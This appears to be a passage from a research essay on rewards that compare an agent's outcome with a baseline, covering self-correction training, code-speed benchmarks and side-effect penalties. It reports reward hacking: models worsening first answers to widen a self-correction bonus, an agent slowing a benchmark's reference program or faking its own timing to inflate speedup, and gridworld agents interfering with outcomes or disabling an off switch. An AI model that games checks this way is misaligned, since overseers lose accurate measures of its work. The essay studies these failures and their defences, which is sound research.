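where U is the person's utility and the average runs over what the default action might have led to, given what actually happened. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 causes a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. The agent then maximizes U − λh. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

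The penalty h measures harm relative to the utility of the default outcome, so lowering that utility also reduces h.

Richens and colleagues use an assistant that manages Alice's investment to show what the comparison adds. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. If it maximizes her expected return, it multiplies the stake by 20, which also multiplies any loss. If it penalizes variance instead, it never makes the $10 trade, and may cancel the investment to avoid fluctuations it did not cause. If it penalizes harm relative to leaving the investment alone, it never lowers Alice's expected return, and makes the $10 trade if λ is high enough. Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials. In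 the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Harms could drop the comparison, but the agent might then cause needless harm. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that for any objective based only on what actually happens, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. An action is needlessly harmful if another would cause less harm and serve the person at least as well.

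When the agent acts only once, it can't lower the comparator. The outcome under the default depends on the patient and the disease, and the agent's choice affects neither. The agent can reduce the penalty only by choosing an action that leaves fewer people worse off.

This changes when the agent acts repeatedly. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* sketches a version for reinforcement learning, in which the agent pays a penalty at every step:

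h(a, s, s′) = E[max{0, R(default in s) − R(a, s, s′)}]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and R is the reward for that step. The default starts from the current state, which the agent's earlier actions helped create. Each step's harm is a comparison of that step's rewards alone, so an action that does damage only later counts as harmless when the agent takes it. Richens and colleagues do not say what follows from this, but a small invented example shows it.

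Suppose that on Tuesday Alice's assistant can either use a savings account that pays her $8 for certain, which is the default, or make a bet that pays $20 or nothing with equal probability. The bet pays $10 on average. Half the time it pays nothing, which is $8 less than the account would have paid, so its expected harm is 4. With λ = 1, the bet scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the account scores 8, so the assistant uses the account.

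Suppose that on Monday the assistant can let the account lapse. No money changes hands that day, so Monday's harm is zero. On Tuesday the default pays nothing, so a lost bet leaves Alice no worse off than the default would, and the bet scores 10. The assistant therefore scores highest by letting the account lapse and then betting. If the designer compared Tuesday's result with what Alice would have had if the assistant had followed the default since Monday, the baseline would stay at 8 and the bet would score 6 again. Designers of side-effect penalties face the same choice of baseline.

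The possible damage is smaller than with Harms's formula. Harm cannot be negative, so lowering the default can at most cancel the penalty, and the agent's score cannot exceed the person's expected return. An agent that always followed the default would cause no harm by this measure, and its score would equal the default's expected return. The best-scoring policy must therefore give the person at least that much on average, as long as the reward correctly measures what they want. Alice's expected payout rises from $8 to $10, but she now has an even chance of getting nothing, which is the risk the penalty was supposed to prevent.

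Other people can also lower the default. In a case that Richens and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs just before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by the basic definition Alice has not harmed him. Richens and colleagues solve this by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed when they consider what would have happened without Alice's theft. Eve stole nothing because Alice got there first, so in this comparison Bob would have kept his clubs, and Alice has harmed him. By the same reasoning, an agent could not excuse a theft by arranging for a second thief to be waiting.

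The same method gives the wrong answer in another of their cases, in which Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice can spare him only by shooting him. If Eve's behaviour stays fixed, Alice has harmed Bob, even though she prevented something worse. Richens and colleagues therefore leave the designer to decide, case by case, which effects of an action to count.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead compare the person's outcome with a fixed default utility, a number between 0 and 1 that is part of the model of the situation. The agent cannot lower a fixed number, but the designer may struggle to choose one. Richens and colleagues object with a case in which Bob has $1, Alice steals some of his money, and Eve replaces it. If the default is the utility of having $1, Bob does not end up below it, so the theft counts as harmless. To count the theft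 as harm, the designer would have to base the default on more money than Bob ever had.

A fixed default also leaves the agent able to influence part of the comparison. The definition that Beckers and colleagues use counts an action as harmful only if some alternative would have led to a better outcome, and an agent may be able to remove the better alternatives beforehand. Once Alice's account has lapsed, neither of Tuesday's options would have saved her from a losing bet, so a designer who judged only Tuesday's decision would find no harm in it.

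## Do models worsen what they are compared with to show a larger gain?

Harms found the flaw in his formula before anyone had built an AI that used it. Researchers have seen a similar failure when training language models to fix their own mistakes. In at least two projects that rewarded models for how much a revised answer improved on the first one, training made the first answers worse. In a separate study of programming tests, an agent raised its score by slowing down the program that the test compared with its own.

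### A bonus for self-correction

Asking a language model to check its work can make the work worse. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt. Researchers then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The model corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%, which lowered its accuracy to 41.4%.

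*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* reports these figures, along with a training method, SCoRe, meant to remove the weakness. The researchers first tried rewarding only the revised answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, because a model can do equally well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore adds the bonus α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first answer and the revision, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Over the whole exchange the rewards come to

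r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

The first answer's weight is 1 − α. It is negative whenever α is greater than 1, and the researchers recommend such values. With α = 10, the totals are:

| First answer | Revised answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

If training credited these totals to both answers, a model that knew the solution would earn 2 by giving it twice and 11 by giving a wrong answer first.

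SCoRe avoids this by assigning credit turn by turn. The first answer is trained on r₁ alone, and the bonus counts only towards the revision, so the bonus doesn't directly reward a wrong first answer. For the revision, r₁ is already fixed and acts as a baseline, so on average the bonus multiplies the revision's reward by 1 + α, which gives revising more weight in training. The separation is incomplete because the same parameters produce both answers, and a change that improves one may affect the other.

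The other protection comes from an earlier stage of training. In that stage, SCoRe rewards only the revision and subtracts a heavy KL penalty on the first answer:

r₂ − β₂ · D(current first answers ‖ original first answers)

The penalty keeps first answers close to the original model's. Its stated purpose was to stop the model from repeating itself, but it also discourages the model from learning to give wrong first answers. It discourages better first answers just as much, so the next stage relaxes it to a light KL penalty on both answers and adds the bonus.

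The results, on models that are now two generations or more out of date, were as follows:

| Test | First answers, before and after | Revised answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH), Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% → 60.0% | 41.4% → 64.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval), Gemini 1.0 Pro | 53.7% → 52.4% | 56.7% → 64.6% |

In mathematics, the model's first answers improved along with its ability to revise them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gain from revising rose from 3.0 points to 12.2, and 1.3 points of that rise came from worse first answers. That drop is about two problems, too few to suggest that the model had learned to give worse first answers to increase the gain.

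The researchers also trained a version without the bonus on the mathematics problems. Its first answers were right 60.0% of the time, the same as with the bonus, but its revised answers were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% with the bonus. The bonus therefore improved the revisions without visibly lowering the accuracy of the first answers. A model they trained to answer only once reached 61.8%, so training for two answers may have lowered first-answer accuracy by nearly two points, with or without the bonus.

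### A smaller minus sign

SCoRe's KL penalty doesn't suit every model. When Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, training collapsed. Of this model's wrong revisions, 93% were almost identical to the first answer, compared with 32% for Gemini. A penalty that kept the first answer from changing therefore kept the revision from changing too.

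Cho and colleagues wanted another way to protect the first answer. They warned that a model rewarded only for r₂ − r₁ might degrade its first answer to widen the difference. Their method, CoCoS, adds back part of the first answer's reward:

γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂ − (1 − γ)r₁

Here γ sets how much of r₁ to add back, and each reward is the share of tests that the model's program passes. When Cho and colleagues set γ to 0, training often widened the difference by lowering r₁. They say the model did this deliberately, although reinforcement can produce the same behavior without the model planning it. This is the most direct published observation of the failure, but the evidence is learning curves for a small model, and Cho and colleagues don't count how often it occurred.

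When γ was set to 1, only r₂ remained, and the model did not learn to correct itself. CoCoS uses 0.5, which makes the reward r₂ − 0.5r₁. This still subtracts r₁, and CoCoS credits the total to both answers, so the first answer lacks the protection that SCoRe gives it. A completely wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1, while two fully right answers earn 0.5.

Accuracy at the first attempt nevertheless rose from 9.0% to 45.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and accuracy after revision reached 54.2%. Most of the rise at the first attempt was a recovery, since the original model had scored 43.8% with three worked examples. The model that scored 9.0% answered without worked examples, and Cho and colleagues had already fine-tuned it on other code. When they trained only the revision, accuracy at the first attempt was 46.4%, slightly higher than with CoCoS. First answers also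 improved in two other small models on MBPP. The only fall was in one of these models on a different set of problems, from 27.3% to 26.2%.

The reported accuracies suggest why the minus sign did so little harm. After training, the model kept 96% of its right first answers right and fixed 20% of its wrong ones. If each answer earned either 1 or 0, the average reward after each kind of start would be:

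| | After a right first answer | After a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.20 |
| γ = 0 | 0.96 − 1 = −0.04 | 0.20 |

With γ at 0.5, a right first answer still led to a higher reward, but only because the model was poor at fixing mistakes. If it could fix more than 46% of its wrong answers, it would earn more by starting with a wrong one. The 20% fix rate also comes from ordinary mistakes, most of them presumably on problems that were hard for the model. If the model gave a wrong answer to a problem it could solve, it could fix that answer much more easily. The reward r₂ − 0.5r₁ may therefore be safe only while training has not led the model to this strategy.

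*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write the code that produces a given chart image, and adds a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the revision scores higher than the first answer. This could make cheating easy, because the model can earn the full bonus by making its first answer only slightly worse. But the method also rewards the first answer, and it begins training with several revisions of one shared first answer, so any differences in reward among them come only from the revisions. The model's first answers improved during training.

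### Training a model to argue with itself

Language models often give up a right answer when somebody disputes it. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, by Soheil Abbasloo and Peng Cheng of Microsoft Research, describes a way to train them out of this, called Self-Disagreement. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, then judges that argument and gives a final answer. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is the sum of:

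- 1 for a right first answer
- 0.4 for judging correctly whether the opposing answer was right
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the opposing answer were both wrong
- −0.5 for abandoning a right first answer, or for ending on a wrong answer after rejecting a right challenge

The double payment rewards a model for finding an answer that neither side had offered. It also gives the model a possible reason to start with a wrong answer. If the model always judges the opposing answer correctly and ends on the right answer, it earns:

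| First answer | Opposing answer | Reward | Reward without payment for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The reward for a right first answer exactly offsets the incentive created by the double reward. A wrong first answer can at most match the total score of a right one, and it scores lower if the opposing answer happens to be right or the model fails to recover. Without the first-answer reward, a model could gain a full point by starting wrong.

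A model can exploit the reward by making its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct. According to an appendix, this "has been observed in this codebase". The appendix gives no figures and does not identify which version of the reward led to the behaviour. This is evidence that training can produce the behaviour, but not of how often or how strongly.

Abbasloo and Cheng therefore checked whether first answers got worse during training, and they did not. Averaged over nine tests, Self-Disagreement raised first-answer accuracy from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Training could still have held first answers down, because accuracy might otherwise have risen further. A model trained on the same data to answer only once is a better comparison. The Qwen3-8B version of that model reached 54.1%, so there is no sign that Self-Disagreement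 held first answers down.

The model could also make its task easier by arguing badly against itself. The opposing argument receives no reward, so training does not directly reinforce weak opposing arguments. But the same weights write them, so they could still get worse by accident. To check for this, Abbasloo and Cheng tested the model against challengers that did not change. Against a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B, the trained model ended on the right answer 73.2% of the time and the original model 60.5%, so most of the improvement could not have come from weaker opposing arguments. The trained models also copied the opposing answer less often than models that received no reward for their final answers.

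Abbasloo and Cheng also trained the same models with SCoRe for comparison, setting α to 10. Although the first answer's weight in the combined total was −9, Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy rose to 55.3%, which fits the view that crediting each turn separately protects the first answer. On several tests, Gemma-2 9B's first answers improved less with SCoRe than with the other methods. On SAT mathematics questions, their accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%, while every other training method reached at least 82%. This may be because the KL penalty kept SCoRe's first answers close to the original model's for half of the training.

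### When differences cancel

Rewarding progress is an old idea in reinforcement learning. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that they had rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal. The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential-based shaping, a standard way to reward progress, avoids such problems.

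The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as its closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over an episode add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a bicycle that rides in a circle gains nothing. These potentials also cancel with discounting. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose the starting state, so this total is the same for every policy. The extra rewards can help the agent learn faster, but they cannot change which policy is best.

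A bonus for self-correction looks like potential-based shaping, with the quality of the current draft as the potential. The potential is zero before the model writes anything, so full shaping would give a reward of α(r₁ − 0) for the first answer and α(r₂ − r₁) for the revision, a total of αr₂ before any adjustment at the end. Lowering r₁ would gain nothing, because it would reduce the first term by as much as it raised the second. SCoRe's bonus omits the first term and measures improvement from r₁, which the model controls. The proof for potential-based shaping does not cover this case, so SCoRe has to rely on how it assigns credit to keep the model from lowering r₁.

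Rewarding the first answer as well as the improvement would remove the incentive to give a bad first answer, but also the extra incentive to revise. CoCoS with γ = 1 gives both rewards, r₁ + (r₂ − r₁), and it did not teach the model to correct itself. A bonus that makes self-correction more attractive than a good first answer cannot also be guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The guarantee also fails if an agent can act before the counting begins. Suppose a cleaning robot starts work at eight, and from nine it earns a point for every object it puts away and loses a point for every object it takes out. If it empties a drawer and refills it after nine, it earns no net points. But if it empties the drawer at half past eight, it loses no points and can earn some after nine by putting the contents away. The designer can prevent this by counting from eight.

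### Speed compared with a reference program

Benchmarks for writing faster programs also compare an agent's work with a reference. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave language models 250 pieces of AI software and asked for versions that would run faster on a graphics processor. They scored each correct program by its speedup:

speedup = reference time / time of the new program

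Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a subtraction:

log(speedup) = log(reference time) − log(time of the new program)

An agent can therefore double its score by halving its own program's time or by doubling the reference's. The hardware limits how fast a program can run, but not how slow the reference can become. KernelBench times the reference and the new program on the same machine instead of relying on a published time, because Ouyang and colleagues expected developers to use the benchmark on many kinds of hardware.

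*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in agent benchmarks. One agent tries to pass a test without doing the task, another repairs the scoring program, and a third checks that the test still accepts proper solutions. On one KernelBench task, the attacking agent found that it could raise the measured speedup either by making its own code faster or by making the reference code slower. It slowed the reference and recorded a speedup of 93,862.

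The researchers had told the agent to look for exploits and let it read the scoring code. Under these conditions, attacking agents succeeded in slowing the reference twice. Agents that could not see the scoring code never did so in 49 attempts at the same task, although Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent could get the idea from the speedup formula alone. The case is good evidence that an agent searching for exploits can find this one, but little evidence that agents often do so in ordinary work.

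Agents fake their own program's time much more often than they slow the reference. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 of 250 programs from an ordinary training run, which didn't ask for exploits, used a loophole in the timing. The loophole made the new programs look faster and left the reference alone. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes a program that reused stored results and appeared to run 5,309 times faster than the reference, but was 20 times faster on fresh inputs. Agents probably fake their own program's time more often because they already control the program they submit, whereas they have to reach outside it to slow the reference.

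### Protecting the reference time

The most direct defence is to time the reference before the agent's program runs, so that the agent's code cannot affect the reference time. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 programming problems from NVIDIA, does this by preparing the reference times separately and passing them to the process that runs the submitted program.

A stored time is accurate only while the hardware and software stay the same. Developers can check for drift by submitting the unmodified reference program as if it were an agent's work, which should give a speedup of 1. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), such runs gave a median of 0.999, but individual results ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, so small gains can be hard to tell from timing error. The same check would reveal a lasting slowdown of the reference, because the unmodified program would then show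 a speedup above 1.

When a benchmark must time both programs during the test, it can run them in separate processes so that neither can alter the other's code or memory. Separate processes may still compete for the same chip, so Lin and colleagues run only one test at a time on each processor and lock its clock speed. Zhong and colleagues' repairing agents also added separate processes, along with several other protections. On the KernelBench task used for evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the original scoring program in 76% of its attacks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. After the repairs, neither model succeeded.

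The repaired scoring program also rejected every legitimate solution that the two models wrote, so the researchers had to relax it, partly by removing some of the separation between processes. The relaxed version accepted 98% of Gemini's legitimate solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still stopped all the attacks in the evaluation. However, the evaluation may not have tested the exploit that slows the reference. Zhong and colleagues took the attacks they suggested to the models from public reports, which did not include this exploit, and no agent had found it without seeing the scoring code. It is still unclear whether the relaxed version would stop it.

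Lin and colleagues also compare each program with a limit that no software can change. They calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak computing speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

SOL stands for "speed of light". One of their examples multiplies two matrices and adds a third. At full speed the arithmetic would take about 0.06 milliseconds and moving the data about 0.016. The processor can do both at once, so the limit is the longer time, 0.06 milliseconds. The score for a correct program is then

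S = 1 / [1 + (T_k − T_SOL)/(T_b − T_SOL)]

where T_k is the new program's time and T_b is the time of a baseline program, which an AI system optimized in advance. With a limit of 50 milliseconds and a baseline of 100, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

Because the score cannot exceed 1, slowing the baseline could never produce a result like 93,862, but it could still raise the score. If an agent could raise T_b from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, a program that took 100 milliseconds would score 0.95 instead of 0.5. The hardware limit alone would not prevent this, but SOL-ExecBench also fixes T_b beforehand. *Accelerate Bench* has a bounded score too, the share of running time that the agent saves, so a twofold speedup earns 0.5 and a tenfold one 0.9. An agent that achieved a twofold speedup could still raise its score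 from 0.5 to 0.9 by making the reference five times slower.

The limit can also help detect errors. If a program seems to run faster than the hardware allows, either the calculated limit or the measured time is wrong. *HPCAgent-Bench* uses a similar check and several others, which together flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions for a person to inspect. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combined checks for physically impossible times with fixed rules and a language model that looked for cheating in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. In live programming competitions, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after they added this system. These figures cover every kind of cheating, and a check on the submitted program's time would not detect a slowed reference, because the program's own time would look normal. A limit on the ratio would detect a speedup of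 93,862 but might miss a speedup of 2.

A reference can also be too slow without any tampering. In *Accelerate Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, about 2.2 times faster. Standard build and runtime settings made it 2.23 times faster with no changes to the code. When *Accelerate Bench* used such settings as the reference wherever they applied, the model's overall score fell from 50.6% to 48.5%.

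Replacing a baseline with a better one can again let an agent set its own starting level. Lin and colleagues may replace a baseline with a faster program once a person has reviewed that program. Suppose the baseline is 100 milliseconds and the limit is 50, and an agent has written programs that take 60 and 75 milliseconds. Suppose also that its first submission becomes the baseline for the second round. If it submits the faster program in both rounds, it scores 0.83 and then 0.5, a total of 1.33. If it submits the slower program first and the faster one second, it scores 0.67 and then 0.71, a total of 1.38. An agent scored over both rounds would therefore do better by holding back its faster program in the first.

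## Can a penalty for side effects cause damage?

A designer wants an agent to do less damage along the way, but doesn't want it to slow down a reference program. A side-effect penalty can still cause damage, because it measures damage by comparing the world with some other version of it, and an agent can sometimes make the two more alike by doing damage. In simulated worlds, agents have lowered such penalties by keeping food from a hungry person, putting a rescued vase back in danger and destroying newly grown patterns. Agents without the penalty mostly did none of these things.

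### Baselines and deviation measures

A general penalty for changing the world can cover damage that the designer did not think to list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from two parts. The baseline state s′ is the version of the world that serves as the standard. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state s and the baseline into a number. At each step the agent receives

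r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, an agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. An agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps.

There are three common baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
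- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

"Doing nothing" means taking a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, or how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x is

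R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor and the maximum runs over the agent's possible policies. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), which hits its maximum as soon as the agent does one thing that it cannot undo. Breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one.

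Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states x:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. If there are 100 states and breaking a vase makes 50 of them permanently unreachable, the deviation is 0.5 (without discounting). If a second accident makes another 20 unreachable, the deviation rises to 0.7.

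Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best discounted return the agent could get on that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

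Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

and the agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times this penalty, divided by a scale. One natural scale, according to Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no-op).

Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 8 on another after a no-op. If breaking a vase leaves the first at 10 but cuts the second to 2, the penalty is 6, or one third after dividing by 18, the sum of the two no-op values. An action that raised the second value from 8 to 14 would get the same penalty, because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing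 their tasks.

### Sushi and a vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and touching the sushi makes the trip neither faster nor slower.

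With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt. If the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so relative reachability penalizes the agent for a loss it did not cause. The agent can avoid the penalty only by keeping the food from the person. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the person eats the sushi in that baseline too.

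In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. If the penalty is 3 per step and the agent leaves the vase off the belt for 15 steps, it scores 50 − 45 = 5. If it puts the vase back so that the deviation lasts only 4 steps, it scores 50 − 12 = 38. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by penalizing each change only once, when the agent makes it.

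A third gridworld has a box in the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it will stay for ever, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere less awkward. In a fourth, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. These combinations of baseline and measure failed:

| Test | Failure | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|
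| Sushi | Took the food off the belt | Starting state with relative reachability or attainable utility |
| Vase | Put the vase back on the belt | Inaction with discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, or any measure that also charges for gains |
| Box | Pushed the box into the corner | Unreachability with every baseline |
| Off switch | Disabled the switch | Inaction with relative reachability or attainable utility, if the measure charges only for losses |

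(Attainable utility that charged only for losses gave mixed results on the vase test.)

Krakovna and colleagues scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. Agents with no penalty averaged 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, while agents with penalties that failed these tests mostly scored 0. The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failures.

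With the inaction baseline, no measure passed all four tests. Agents using versions of relative reachability that penalized gains in reachability put the vase back, and agents using versions that did not penalize gains disabled the off switch. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed the first three tests, but Krakovna and colleagues did not run the fourth.

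Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed the sushi test only because the measure is so crude. The agent can never restore the exact starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the agent does.

### Destroying new growth in SafeLife

Interference also appeared in a larger and less predictable world. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a game on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent creates patterns in marked places or removes unwanted red ones, then leaves through an exit. Green patterns are fragile and don't affect its reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

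Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple starting-state penalty. An agent lost λ of reward whenever a cell changed from its starting value and regained λ whenever it restored a cell to that value. It therefore gained nothing by repeatedly changing a cell and restoring it. But it also lost λ for every cell that a spawner filled, and could regain that reward by killing the new cell.

They then tested the agents on 100 fixed levels, ten times each. On levels with spawners where the task was to remove red patterns, the averages were:

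| Penalty λ | Share of task done | Steps taken | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The side-effect scores measure how much the board differs from what it would have been without the agent, as a fraction of the maximum possible damage. Yellow cells appear at random, so even an agent that never touched them would score about 0.1. By that baseline, the agent without a penalty left them mostly alone. With λ at 0.5, the agent disrupted nearly all of them, while the damage to green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. It also stayed in the level for almost the full 1,000 steps. Each new level would have brought new penalties for spawned cells, which gave it a reason not to finish. With λ at 1.5, the agent left the yellow cells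 alone again, but only because it did almost nothing.

The result depended on the task. When agents had to create patterns near spawners, yellow side effects stayed at about 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, and then rose to 0.27. On levels without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects as intended, but agents also completed less of the task. In the removal task, raising λ from 0 to 2 cut green side effects from 0.27 to 0.10 and the share of the task completed from 0.76 to 0.53.

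### Damage that becomes the default

The stepwise baseline avoids both interference and offsetting, but it starts from a state the agent has already affected. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, so there is little to penalize. When the vase hits the ground, the penalty excludes the breakage because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

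Designers can handle this case by adding inaction rollouts. A program simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline. The vase breaks in only one of the two simulations, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which rollouts still fail. An agent has to go to a shop and must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open.

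Suppose that a broken vase costs 5 and closing the door costs 1 in lost time. The agent's total costs are:

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 5 | At least 6 |
| Inaction since the start | 5 | 1 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for closing the door may exceed 6, because saving the vase now departs from the default. The agent in the earlier section that let Alice's savings account lapse exploited the same kind of baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 blog post by Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika), gives a more alarming version. A car accelerates towards its destination and will keep moving by default, while a pedestrian ahead is crossing at a red light. The car already incurred the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so the penalty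 gives it no reason to stop and may even discourage braking.

### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore reward the agent for its ability to carry out a range of possible future tasks. If task i would take the agent n steps from its current state, the ability to do that task is worth γⁿ, or zero if the task has become impossible.

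This reward alone brings interference back, since an agent can keep more tasks possible by stopping a person from eating the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues give an exact test: the agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, any policy earns more auxiliary reward than the default policy, such as doing nothing.

In their smallest example, the world changes irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. From state 0 the agent can still reach both states, but from state 1 it can reach only state 1. It gains by preventing the change if

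F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that a future task will require each state. With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless state 1 is at least 100 times as likely to be needed as state 0.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the default policy from the start and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns its reward only once both have finished. In a world without randomness, a task is then worth

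γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

where n′ is the number of steps the reference agent would need. If the person eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that requires it. That task is worth zero whatever the real agent does, so saving the sushi earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy can then beat the default on the auxiliary reward alone, though the proof does not cover random environments.

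The experiments measured failures per episode in five gridworlds. In this set, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the last two gridworlds, the agent collects coins among two or three boxes, which it can push into places where it can't get them back out.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
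| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
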